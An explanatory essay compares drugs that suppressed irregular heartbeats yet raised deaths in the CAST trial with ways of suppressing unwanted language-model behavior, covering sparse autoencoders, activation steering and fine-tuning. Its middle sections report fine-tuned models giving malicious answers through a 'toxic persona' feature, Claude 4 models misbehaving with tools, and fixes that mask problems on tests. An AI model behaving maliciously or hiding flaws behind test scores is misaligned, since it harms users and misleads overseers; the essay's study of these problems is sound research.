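# Surrogate endpoints and symptomatic treatment in medicine as lessons for suppressing model behaviors

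## Markers, symptoms and causes in patients and in language models

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use to judge a treatment in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. Symptomatic treatment relieves a symptom without changing the underlying disease. In both cases, the disappearance of a sign of trouble doesn't show that the trouble is gone. Some drugs have corrected the sign while killing patients, but others that only relieve a symptom are still the right thing to prescribe.

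Developers of large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar question. When a model shows an unwanted behavior, they can often stop it without changing the training that produced it. Some already describe this problem in medical terms. In *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety training at the AI company Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) judged that training a model directly on a test it had failed would probably fix the symptom but not the underlying problem. This is an argument by analogy, and readers need exact terms for both medicine and language models to tell where it holds.

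### Blood pressure and stroke

The Institute of Medicine's *Glossary* (2011) defines high blood pressure, or hypertension, in adults as usually a top number of 140 or more or a bottom number of 90 or more. The condition can thicken and stiffen artery walls, damage the heart, and raise the risk of stroke, yet the person who has it may notice nothing. As Ellenberg (1993) pointed out in *Surrogate endpoints*, lowering blood pressure has no immediate benefit in itself, since the patient does not move better or enjoy life more. Doctors lower it to make heart attacks and strokes less likely.

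Stroke is the clinical outcome here, the thing that matters directly to the patient. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016) defines a clinical outcome in terms of how a person "feels, functions or survives". The blood pressure reading is a marker, a measured sign of a condition. A language model's score on one test is a marker in the same sense.

A marker becomes a surrogate endpoint when researchers use it in place of the clinical outcome to judge whether a treatment works. Surrogates give faster results, since a blood pressure drug changes blood pressure within weeks, while strokes take years to accumulate. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite a trial that measured the change in daytime blood pressure after two months in place of stroke, coronary heart disease, heart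 failure and death from any cause. They also cite estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials base their main result on a surrogate, depending on the field and the definition used.

A marker that predicts an outcome can still be a bad surrogate for it. Gray hair predicts stroke because both become more common with age, but dyeing it does not prevent strokes. Blood pressure is a better surrogate because it lies on the causal path to stroke, but that does not make it reliable for every drug. Ellenberg described how a drug may improve the marker but do little for the outcome, or cause separate harm that outweighs the benefit. A marker that works for one class of drugs may also mislead for another class with a different mechanism. A drug may also help in a way the marker does not reflect, and so appear useless when judged by that marker.

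The most extreme failure of a surrogate is the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker that predicts the outcome but makes the outcome worse. The standard example is heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths. Blood pressure has a much better record as a surrogate. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) classifies lower blood pressure as a validated surrogate for fewer strokes, heart attacks and deaths, so regulators can approve a new blood pressure drug based on blood pressure readings alone.

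Symptomatic treatment is different from relying on a surrogate endpoint, although people easily confuse the two. Very high blood pressure sometimes causes headaches. A painkiller relieves the headache without lowering the pressure, while a drug that lowers the pressure treats the cause. The painkiller has a real benefit, because pain is part of how a person feels and is therefore a clinical outcome in its own right. But it is dangerous if the headache was the only thing that would have sent the patient to a doctor, because it removes the warning. This is masking, meaning relief or suppression that hides the sign by which someone would have noticed a continuing problem.

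### From training to internal activity

A language model is a neural network, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as layers of connected processing nodes, or "neurons". Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Text enters as lists of numbers, each layer transforms those numbers using its weights, and the last layer produces the next word or piece of a word. The intermediate numbers are the model's activations, or internal activity, and they change with every input, while the weights stay fixed when people use the model.

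An algorithm, rather than a person, sets a language model's weights. During pre-training, the long first stage, the model predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. Developers then train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they show it examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs.

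A developer controls a model's behavior only indirectly, by choosing data and rewards. A reward can reinforce behavior that its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a model's frequent goblin metaphors to a reward the company had designed to encourage a playful, "nerdy" personality. The metaphors then appeared in conversations where nobody had selected that personality.

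### Features and how researchers find them

Looking for the single neuron responsible for a behavior mostly fails, because the useful units of analysis are patterns across many neurons. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a recognizable concept, trait or behavior. If one layer's activity is a list of 4,000 numbers, that list marks a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction specifies how much to raise or lower each number. The further the activity lies along that direction, the more active the feature is. The usual hypothesis is that a model can hold more features than its space has dimensions because very many directions can be almost perpendicular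 to one another.

Researchers who already have a trait in mind can find its direction by contrast. *Persona Matters* (2026) sets out the steps. For each trait the experimenters write one instruction that encourages it and one that elicits its opposite, then put the same 20 questions to the model under both. They record the activity at every layer, average it over the words of each response, and subtract:

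direction = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Both sets of answers respond to the same questions, so much of what comes from the questions cancels out. But any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as the length of the answers, becomes part of the direction along with the trait. The method also finds only traits that someone thought to look for.

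A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second, smaller kind of network that researchers train on the activity of the model under study. Its first half, the encoder, converts the activity *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results, plus a constant *b*, to rebuild the original:

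x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimizes the sum of two penalties:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

The first part grows when the rebuilt activity differs from the real one. The second grows when many features are active at once, and λ sets how heavily that counts. The autoencoder therefore describes each moment of activity using a few features from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one word or word piece. Researchers name each feature afterwards by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and working out what they share. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Others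 related to deception or flattery.

The autoencoders' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which could leave up to about a third unexplained. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million word pieces. Templeton and colleagues also wrote that they had no rigorous way to check whether features capture what the model computes.

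Steering offers a partial check. It means adding to or subtracting from a feature while the model runs, without changing its weights. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, write it as

h′ = h + α n̄ v

where *h* is the activity at one layer, *v* is the feature's direction, *n̄* adjusts for the typical size of activity at that layer, and α is the strength that the experimenter picks. A positive α amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Stop adding the term, and the model is exactly as it was. When Anthropic researchers amplified the bridge feature, Claude answered a question about its physical form by declaring that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A change in the feature produced a change in behavior, so the feature was doing some of the work.

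Activity alone would not have proved this. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the question "What is the color of grass?" activated two features that both seemed to represent "green". Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the second had no effect. For that question, the second feature was like the gray hair, present but irrelevant. It was related to the numerical codes that programmers use for colors, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

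### Five fixes and where they act

Put together, the steps form a chain:

training data and rewards → weights → internal activity, including features → behavior → harm

Harm to people is the counterpart of the clinical outcome. A developer who wants to prevent it can step in at several places.

| Fix | Where it acts | What it leaves as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | The text the model receives, and through it the activity | Weights, data and rewards |
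| Steering | One feature, while the model runs | Weights, data and rewards |
| Training on the test | Weights, through examples resembling a test the model failed | The data and rewards that taught the behavior |
| Retraining on other data | Weights, through examples unlike the test | Depends on what went wrong in training |
| Removing the reward at fault | The training procedure | Models that have already gone through it |

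Suppression is any fix that lowers a feature or behavior but leaves in place the training that produced it. The top three rows of the table are all forms of suppression. Training on the test is included because, although it changes the weights, it adds new training without correcting the data or rewards behind the old behavior. It also makes the test a less reliable marker. If a patient takes a blood pressure tablet only on the mornings of clinic visits, the clinic's readings will be excellent, but a home reading on another day would give a truer picture. For a model, the equivalent of the home reading is a held-out test, which uses situations unlike those the developers used to build the fix.

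An upstream fix changes the training data, rewards or procedure that produced the behavior. OpenAI made one when it removed the reward that favored mentions of goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. However, removing a reward does not change a model already trained with it. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the habit, so the company also added an instruction to that model's prompt in its coding tool.

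Retraining on other data is harder to classify. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's Claude 4 models misbehaved when given software tools largely because nearly all of their safety training consisted of ordinary chat. If so, adding the missing kind of training is an upstream fix. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied the opposite situation, in which harmful data was present. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of such answers to 0.1%. Retraining on correct health advice reduced malicious answers nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. The health data seems to have reduced the spread of malicious behavior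 to other topics more than it corrected the insecure coding.

### A cause of what?

Whether a fix "treats the cause" depends on the problem in question. High blood pressure is a cause of stroke, so a tablet that lowers it treats a cause. But high blood pressure can itself be the effect of another problem, such as a narrowed kidney artery, and in relation to that problem the tablet treats only an effect. In most patients, doctors never find a single cause of the high blood pressure, but they still prescribe the tablet, with good reason.

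Features are in the same middle position. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activity before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice, looked for the features whose activity had risen most, and used them to steer the models. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Amplifying it made the original model give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers, so by this test the feature causes the behavior.

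The feature is also a product of training. The researchers suggest, as a plausible explanation they do not claim to have proved, that the model learned a range of characters during pre-training, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice then strengthened the bad characters, because they make wrong advice more probable, and this also brought out the rest of their behavior. A developer who subtracts the feature therefore treats a cause of the behavior that is itself an effect of the data. This may not be enough, because harmful data can also act through other features. Wang and colleagues found ten features that strongly controlled the misbehavior, and different bad datasets activated different ones. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

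The toxic persona feature was also useful as a marker. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the test for malicious answers still gave a score of zero. Malicious answers appeared when more of the data was bad. A developer who used steering to suppress the feature and also relied on it for early warning would risk missing the next batch of bad data.

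## The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats and raised deaths

Cardiologists in the 1980s also treated the warning sign itself. They counted extra heartbeats to identify heart attack survivors at risk, then counted them again to judge whether a drug was protecting those patients. Several new drugs were very effective at lowering the count. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began enrolling patients in 1987, two of these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

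### Why doctors treated the extra beats

A normal heartbeat starts in a small group of cells at the top of the heart and spreads as an electrical wave to the ventricles, the lower chambers that pump blood out. Sometimes a patch of ventricle fires on its own before the next wave arrives, causing a ventricular premature beat, or extra beat. Healthy people have them too, and often don't notice.

Irregular ventricular beats are more worrying after a heart attack, in which a blocked artery kills part of the heart muscle by cutting off its blood supply. The damaged tissue around the scar tends to produce extra beats. It can also sustain ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the ventricles quiver and pump almost no blood, causing death within minutes. Heart attack survivors with irregular ventricular beats were two to four times as likely to die as those without them, and the link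 held among patients whose hearts pumped equally well.

If a badly timed extra beat could trigger fibrillation, a drug that removed such beats should prevent deaths. But the extra beats might have been only a sign of damaged heart muscle, and removing them would then leave the risk of death unchanged.

Many doctors acted as though the beats were triggers. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991), the main report of CAST's results, notes that doctors often treated the beats with drugs. Doctors had little evidence that this saved lives. According to Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack*, earlier trials had only tested whether the drugs reduced abnormal rhythms, and a systematic review in 1983 found no evidence that they reduced deaths. Beta blockers, an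 older class of heart drug, did reduce deaths. But it was unclear whether they did so by suppressing irregular beats or in some other way, according to the trial's official summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

Flecainide went on sale in the US in 1986 and encainide in 1987. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved them for life-threatening heart rhythms, and for milder ones that caused symptoms if the doctor judged the benefit worth the risk, but doctors used them more widely. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, described the drugs as extremely popular for suppressing benign extra beats, and said that advertisements in medical journals had played down their potential to cause dangerous rhythms. By April 1989, the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

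### What the pilot study could and could not show

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government research agency, started a pilot study in 1982 to find out whether a large trial was feasible. It enrolled 502 patients and assigned about 100 each to encainide, flecainide, moricizine, imipramine or a placebo. According to *Recruitment and baseline description of patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study* (1988), patients had to have at least ten extra beats an hour on a recording made 6 to 60 days after their heart attack. A treatment counted as successful if it cut extra beats by at least 70%.

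The pilot went well by that standard. *The Cardiac Arrhythmic Pilot Study* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that encainide, flecainide and moricizine all suppressed the beats better than placebo. More than 70% of the patients who began the follow-up phase on one of these three drugs were still taking it at the end. Patients on encainide and flecainide had fewer adverse effects than those on placebo. The investigators dropped imipramine and took the other three drugs into the main trial.

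The results in the placebo group should have made doctors wary of trusting their own experience. Extra beats fell significantly in the first few weeks on placebo and further between the third and twelfth months. This is probably partly because the number of extra beats varies a lot from day to day. If investigators enroll people on a day when the count is high, the next recording will tend to be lower whatever they prescribe. A doctor who gave such a patient a drug would naturally credit it with the whole improvement.

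Within a year, 19% of the placebo group had a serious event, such as death, heart failure or a worse rhythm, that a doctor could have blamed on drug toxicity if the patient had been taking a drug. Serious events were so common in these patients that a doctor could learn almost nothing about a drug from a single death among those taking it.

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a trial registry entry, notes that the pilot was also far too small to settle the matter. At the death rates CAST later found, about eight of 100 patients on encainide or flecainide would have died in ten months, compared with three or four of 100 on placebo, and a gap of that size can easily arise by chance.

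### A run-in that admitted only successes

To enter CAST, patients needed at least six extra beats an hour on a portable heart monitor and some weakness in the heart's pumping. Their ejection fraction, the share of blood in the main ventricle that leaves with each beat, could be no higher than 0.55 within 90 days of their heart attack, or 0.40 after that. The investigators excluded anyone whose irregular beats caused severe symptoms. The remaining patients had few or no symptoms, so the main reason to prescribe the drugs was to prevent deaths.

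Before the comparison with placebo began, each patient went through an open-label run-in, a preliminary period on active treatment during which doctors and patients knew which drug they were using. Doctors tried the drugs at two dose levels, looking for one that reduced extra beats by at least 80% and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. If a drug reached both targets and the patient tolerated it, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to continue it or switch to a matching placebo, without the patient or doctor knowing which. By March 30, 1989, according to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered the run-in and 1,727 (75%) had responded well enough to go on to the placebo comparison.

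CAST used this design to give the theory its best chance. If the trial had admitted everyone and the drugs had failed to save lives, a defender of the theory could have replied that the drugs had not suppressed the beats in enough patients. In CAST, every patient in the drug group had already shown good suppression on the drug they received.

It also favored the drugs, because patients who reacted badly or died in the first days were never randomized, and the comparison left out that harm. This kind of selection can make a treatment look safer than it is. A developer would be making a similar selection if they tried to suppress a feature of a language model and then checked for side effects only on the prompts where the suppression had worked.

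### 63 deaths against 26

Even with that advantage, the drugs did worse than placebo. When the trial's independent safety board reviewed interim results on April 11, 1989, 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped giving both drugs that month, and the institute announced the result through the press before most doctors had heard of it. Maloney described a storm of anxiety among patients and anger among physicians, who had no more information than the people calling them.

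The final count came in 1991. Echt and colleagues had followed 1,498 patients for an average of ten months. Of the 755 on encainide or flecainide, 63 had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, as NEJM Journal Watch reported. The abstract reprinted in the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* divides these deaths by cause:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
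|---|---|---|
| Irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| **All causes** | **63** | **26** |

The absolute risk shows what this meant for patients:

- on drug: 63 ÷ 755 = 8.3%
- on placebo: 26 ÷ 743 = 3.5%
- difference: 4.8 percentage points
- patients treated for each extra death: 1 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 21

For every 21 people who took one of these drugs for ten months, about one died who would have lived on placebo. If the drugs had no effect on deaths from irregular rhythms, a difference in those deaths as large as the one observed would arise by chance about four times in 10,000.

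This is the surrogate paradox at its clearest. Extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them in the patients they killed.

Irregular rhythms caused most, but not all, of the excess deaths. Another 11 patients on the drugs died of a new heart attack with shock, in which the heart is too weak to keep blood circulating, compared with three on placebo. Encainide and flecainide can also weaken the heart's contraction, a harm that counting extra beats would not have revealed.

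### Why doctors had not noticed

Doctors had prescribed these drugs for years before CAST showed that they doubled the death rate. Several things had made the increase hard to notice.

Patients on the drugs gave few warning signs. Echt and colleagues found that more patients died on the drugs than on placebo, but the two groups did not differ in the problems a doctor looks for at a checkup: fainting, heart failure, chest pain, new nonfatal heart attacks, the need for a pacemaker or surgery, and nonfatal worsening of the heart rhythm. The monitor recordings also looked excellent, because the drugs were suppressing irregular beats as intended.

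An individual doctor would not have seen enough deaths to notice the increase either. At the death rates in CAST, a doctor with 20 such patients on the drugs would expect one or two deaths in ten months, compared with none or one without the drugs. All 20 had survived a heart attack, so one death among them would not have surprised anyone.

Pratt and Moye (1990) noted in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* that the manufacturers' records on the two drugs covered more than 3,000 patients but gave no indication that the drugs increased deaths. CAST revealed the danger with fewer than a quarter as many patients taking the drugs, largely because it had a randomized placebo group. The excess deaths continued throughout the trial, whereas doctors had expected any harm to come early. A few days of careful monitoring at the start would therefore have missed most of them. According to Testing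 Treatments, some earlier trials had suggested that drugs of this kind were lethal, but for commercial reasons nobody had reported their results.

Patients' responses to the drugs were also misleading, because those whose irregular beats were easy to suppress were in less danger to begin with. Investigators later compared 1,778 such patients from CAST and its successor with 1,173 whose beats had been hard to suppress. The easily suppressed group had 41% fewer deaths and cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms. Their hearts pumped better on average, and fewer of them had a history of heart failure or an earlier heart attack, but their risk was still 34% lower after the investigators adjusted for such differences.

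A made-up example shows how this could fool a careful doctor. Suppose that without treatment, 4 in 100 patients whose irregular beats are easy to suppress would die within a year, compared with 7 in 100 of the others. If everyone takes a drug that doubles the risk of death, those figures rise to 8 and 14. A doctor who compares the two groups will see that patients with good suppression died much less often, and may conclude that suppression saves lives, even though the drug doubled the deaths in both groups. Crediting a treatment with the good outcomes of people who would have done better anyway is sometimes called the responder fallacy.

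*Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reported that only 3.9% of CAST's placebo patients died within a year, a low rate compared with previous studies of heart attack survivors. Pratt and Moye found that the placebo patients died from irregular rhythms at about the same rate as survivors in earlier trials who had no irregular ventricular beats at all. If the investigators had compared their treated patients with those in older studies instead of with a placebo group, the drugs would have looked much less dangerous.

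### Moricizine and the first two weeks

The third drug, moricizine, showed no clear excess of deaths when the safety board met in April 1989, and the investigators continued testing it in a redesigned trial, CAST-II. They looked for patients at higher risk, who they thought had more to gain. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) explains that patients now had to enter 4 to 90 days after a heart attack and have an ejection fraction of 0.40 or less. Patients with more serious irregular rhythms could join, and doctors could use a higher dose.

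The investigators also changed the run-in by assigning some patients to placebo from the first day and keeping the treatment secret, instead of openly giving everyone a drug. For the first time, they could compare patients who were starting the drug with patients who were not taking it.

In the first 14 days, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it. The investigators stopped the trial early. They had also calculated that continuing to the end would have less than an 8% chance of showing a survival benefit.

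The results were much less alarming among patients who continued past the first phase. American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from irregular rhythms on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the clear harm occurred in the first phase, which the original design had run open-label without a control group. If CAST-II had kept that design and counted only what happened after the run-in, moricizine might have seemed ineffective but fairly harmless.

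CAST measured the harm from encainide and flecainide only in patients who had already tolerated the drugs, so its figure may be too low for people starting them in ordinary practice.

### How the same drug could prevent extra beats and cause fatal ones

In 1991, Echt and colleagues wrote that the mechanisms behind the excess deaths were unknown. The explanations that follow came later, and none is complete.

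Heart cells fire when charged sodium atoms rush in through channels in their surface. Encainide and flecainide block many of these channels, so the cells fire less readily and there are fewer extra beats. But the block also slows the electrical wave as it travels from one cell to the next, especially in muscle with a poor blood supply.

A slow wave is dangerous because of what it can do in damaged tissue. Normally each wave dies out, since every cell it has just passed needs a short rest before it can fire again. Around a scar, however, the wave may find a circular path. If it returns to its starting point after the cells there have recovered, it can go around again and keep going. This is called re-entry, and it happens when

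length of the path ÷ speed of the wave > recovery time of the cells

To illustrate with round numbers, a wave traveling at 50 centimeters a second around a 10-centimeter path gets back to its start after a fifth of a second. If the cells there need a quarter of a second to recover, they can't fire yet and the wave dies out. If a drug slows the wave to 30 centimeters a second, it gets back after a third of a second, when the cells are ready to fire again. Slowing the wave can therefore turn a harmless scar into a circuit that drives the ventricles far too fast, and the rhythm can break down into fibrillation.

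Greenberg, Dwyer and colleagues (1995), in *Interaction of ischaemia and encainide/flecainide treatment*, examined whether the drugs made ischemia more deadly. Ischemia is a shortage of blood in the heart muscle, and it can cause chest pain or a new heart attack. Using CAST's records, they counted each patient's first event, which could be new or worse chest pain, a nonfatal heart attack, or a cardiac death or arrest. There were 131 events on the drugs and 129 on placebo, but 55 of the events on the drugs were fatal, compared with 17 on placebo. They concluded that both groups probably had about the same number of ischemic episodes, and that the drugs made many survivable episodes fatal.

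This would explain why the danger continued for months, since ischemia can return at any time. It would also help explain the lack of warning signs, because a patient could do well on the drug until the next blocked artery. Greenberg and colleagues found no such pattern for heart failure and fainting, which they did not expect ischemia to cause. But they were reanalyzing a trial designed to answer a different question, and they assumed that the chest pain and heart attacks in the records came from ischemia. The similarity of the two totals could also be a coincidence. Echt and colleagues had compared each kind of nonfatal event separately and found no difference between the groups, so the apparent replacement of survivable events by fatal ones depends on counting only each patient's first event.

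Laboratory work partly supports this explanation. *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (Packer, Munger and colleagues, 1997) reviewed experiments with flecainide in hearts damaged by an infarction. In all of them the drug made irregular rhythms easier to start, but these rhythms were mostly stable, and many experiments did not produce the kind that causes sudden death. Packer and colleagues proposed that adrenaline helps make the drug's effect lethal. Adrenaline-like signals reverse flecainide's slowing of the electrical wave in healthy tissue but increase it in damaged tissue. Under stress, the wave would therefore travel at normal speed through healthy tissue and very slowly through damaged tissue, which favors re-entry. This would also fit the observation that beta blockers, which block adrenaline's effects, seemed to protect patients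 in CAST.

If ischemia was the problem, the drugs may be less dangerous to people without it. Only 19% of CAST's patients had undergone a procedure to open their arteries from the inside, and another 19% had undergone bypass surgery, according to a recent review, *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*. Another review, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, accepts the official warning against flecainide for heart attack survivors with weak hearts but argues that doctors wrongly extended it to many other heart conditions. This is a fair reading of the trial, since CAST's investigators wrote in 1989 that they did not know whether the result applied to other patients. But the history of these drugs before CAST shows why a lack of evidence of harm in those patients shouldn't be taken as evidence of safety.

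### How many people died outside the trial

*Testing Treatments* cites an estimate that earlier use of these drugs caused tens of thousands of premature deaths a year in the United States in the late 1980s, more than the number of Americans killed in action in the whole Vietnam War. In *Deadly Medicine*, Thomas Moore put the toll from antiarrhythmic drugs at more than 50,000 deaths in two years.

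The simplest estimate multiplies the extra risk found in CAST by the number of people taking the drugs. With the manufacturers' figure of 200,000 users, an extra risk of 4.8 percentage points gives about 9,700 deaths in ten months, or nearly 12,000 a year. This assumes that every user resembled the patients in CAST, but many did not, since doctors also prescribed the drugs for rhythm problems in the upper chambers of the heart. Moore's figure is twice as many deaths a year, which would require more users, a higher risk or deaths from drugs that were not tested in CAST.

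In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997) looked for the deaths in national statistics. If the drugs had killed thousands of people a year, deaths from coronary disease should have risen above their usual trend when sales rose and dropped back when sales fell by 75% after CAST. They found no such rise and fall. The age-adjusted death rate per 100,000 people was 126 in 1985, before flecainide came out, 114 and 110 in 1987 and 1988, when sales peaked, and 103 in 1990. The rates for the two peak years are slightly below a straight line between 1985 and 1990. The researchers concluded that the data easily ruled out an extra 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year.

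That conclusion is probably too strong. In a population of about 245 million, 6,000 deaths is only about 2.5 per 100,000, and other changes, such as better emergency treatment, could have hidden an increase of that size. Total sales of this broad class of heart drugs also fell slightly in the two years before CAST, which suggests that encainide and flecainide mostly replaced older drugs. If the older drugs were also killing people, the switch would not have raised the national death rate by much. The statistics still make the highest estimates hard to believe. Several thousand deaths is plausible, but nobody has counted them, and the number is much less certain than the trial's result.

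### The device that left the extra beats alone

The implantable defibrillator is strong evidence against concluding from CAST that doctors should have treated the underlying heart disease and left its effects alone. Surgeons place this small device under the skin, with a wire leading to the heart. It monitors the heart's rhythm, and if it detects ventricular fibrillation or a similar lethal rhythm, it delivers a shock that usually restores a normal beat. It doesn't treat the blocked arteries or the scar, and it doesn't prevent extra beats.

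*Improved survival with an implanted defibrillator in patients with coronary disease* (1996) reported the first major trial of the device in heart attack survivors who had not yet had a cardiac arrest. The trial was small, with 196 patients who had weak hearts and short runs of rapid beats, a group in which about 30% would normally die within two years. The defibrillator improved their survival.

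Its successor, the second Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial (MADIT-II), ran from 1997 to 2001 and was much larger. The investigators enrolled 1,232 people who had survived a heart attack and had a weak heart, defined as an ejection fraction of 0.30 or less. Patients did not need to have extra beats to enroll. The investigators randomly assigned 742 patients to receive a defibrillator plus ordinary drug treatment and 490 to receive ordinary treatment alone. After an average of 20 months, 14.2% of the defibrillator group had died, compared with 19.8% of the others. After accounting for how long each patient had been in the trial, the device reduced the risk of death by 31%. The safety committee stopped the trial early because the benefit was already clear.

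In MADIT-II, the death rate was 5.6 percentage points lower with the device, or about one life saved for every 18 people who received it. In CAST, the drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 people who took them. The trials involved different patients and periods, so these numbers can't be compared directly, but the effects are of similar size in opposite directions.

A third trial, *MUSTT*, included both approaches. Its investigators used electrical stimulation to find patients whose hearts could be driven into a dangerous rhythm. They assigned 351 of them to treatment guided by these tests and 352 to no treatment for their rhythm. In the guided group, 46% received a defibrillator and 45% took antiarrhythmic drugs. After two years, 12% of the guided group had died of an irregular rhythm or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 18% of the untreated group. The patients with defibrillators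 accounted for the benefit, while those who took only drugs did no better than the untreated group. This difference between devices and drugs agrees with MADIT-II but is weaker evidence, because doctors, rather than chance, decided who in the guided group got a device.

Both the drugs and the defibrillator act downstream of the heart disease, so acting downstream can't be what went wrong in CAST. The drugs targeted beats that predicted death but may have done little to cause it, and they did so by changing how electricity moved through the whole heart, all day. The defibrillator targets the rhythm that is about to kill the patient and otherwise leaves the heart's rhythm alone. Its investigators also judged it by counting deaths. The device requires surgery, which has risks, and it sometimes gives painful shocks by mistake. The heart disease also continues. But patients who have a defibrillator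 live longer on average, even though they still have the extra beats.

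## Steering one feature of a model and changing others

The heart drugs in CAST did harm that doctors could not detect by counting extra heartbeats, and steering a language model carries a similar risk. Researchers usually steer a model at every word of every answer, although some newer methods act only when a feature leaves its normal range. A developer who steers a model to be more concise may also change how it responds to a dangerous request, and won't discover this by measuring conciseness.

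### How a push spreads

Steering changes *h*, the model's activity at one layer, to

h′ = h + α n̄ v

The vector *v* has length 1, so it sets only the direction of the push. The strength α sets the push's length as a fraction of *n̄*, the typical length of the activity *h*. With α = 0.05, the push is 5% of that typical length.

Suppose *u* is the direction for some other behavior, also with a length of 1. The push immediately changes the activity along *u* by

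α n̄ (v · u)

The term *v · u* is the cosine similarity of the two directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If typical activity has a length of 100 and the similarity is 0.2, steering with α = 0.05 moves the activity by 5 along *v* and by 1 along *u*.

If *u* is perpendicular to *v*, adding *v* changes nothing along *u* at first. But later layers transform the altered activity, which can produce a change along *u*. The formula doesn't show how large that change will be.

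### Sixty-seven behaviors in three models

Ong and colleagues measured side effects across 67 behaviors, from explaining code and showing empathy to refusing risky requests. They used three models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. All three are small by current standards, with roughly 4 to 12 billion weights.

For each behavior, the researchers found a direction by contrasting about 50 pairs of prompts, then checked that steering along it changed the intended behavior. In each Gemma model, 52 of the 67 directions passed this check, and in Qwen 47 did. The researchers could not reliably steer the remaining behaviors, but they still measured how steering other behaviors affected them.

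They then steered one behavior at a time while the model answered 96 prompts. The prompts included vague requests, broken code, questions about a document, angry customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. The variety matters because a behavior can only change where it could appear, and a request to fix code gives little occasion for empathy. For each prompt they used five steering strengths, all weak enough to keep the text coherent, and collected four answers at each. A separate language model graded every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

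This gave 20 graded answers for each prompt. The researchers fitted a straight line to each behavior's score against α and averaged the slopes over the 96 prompts. Each average is one entry in their "cross-effect matrix", which has a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one. Multiplying the slope by the range of α gives the side effect in points. For example, if α runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and the empathy score rises by 4 points per unit of α, the side effect is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 points. The full matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

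Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed an effect that chance was unlikely to explain. That is about 22 side effects per steered behavior in the smallest model and 32 or 33 in the other two. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded a full point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (making unrequested suggestions) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed nine.

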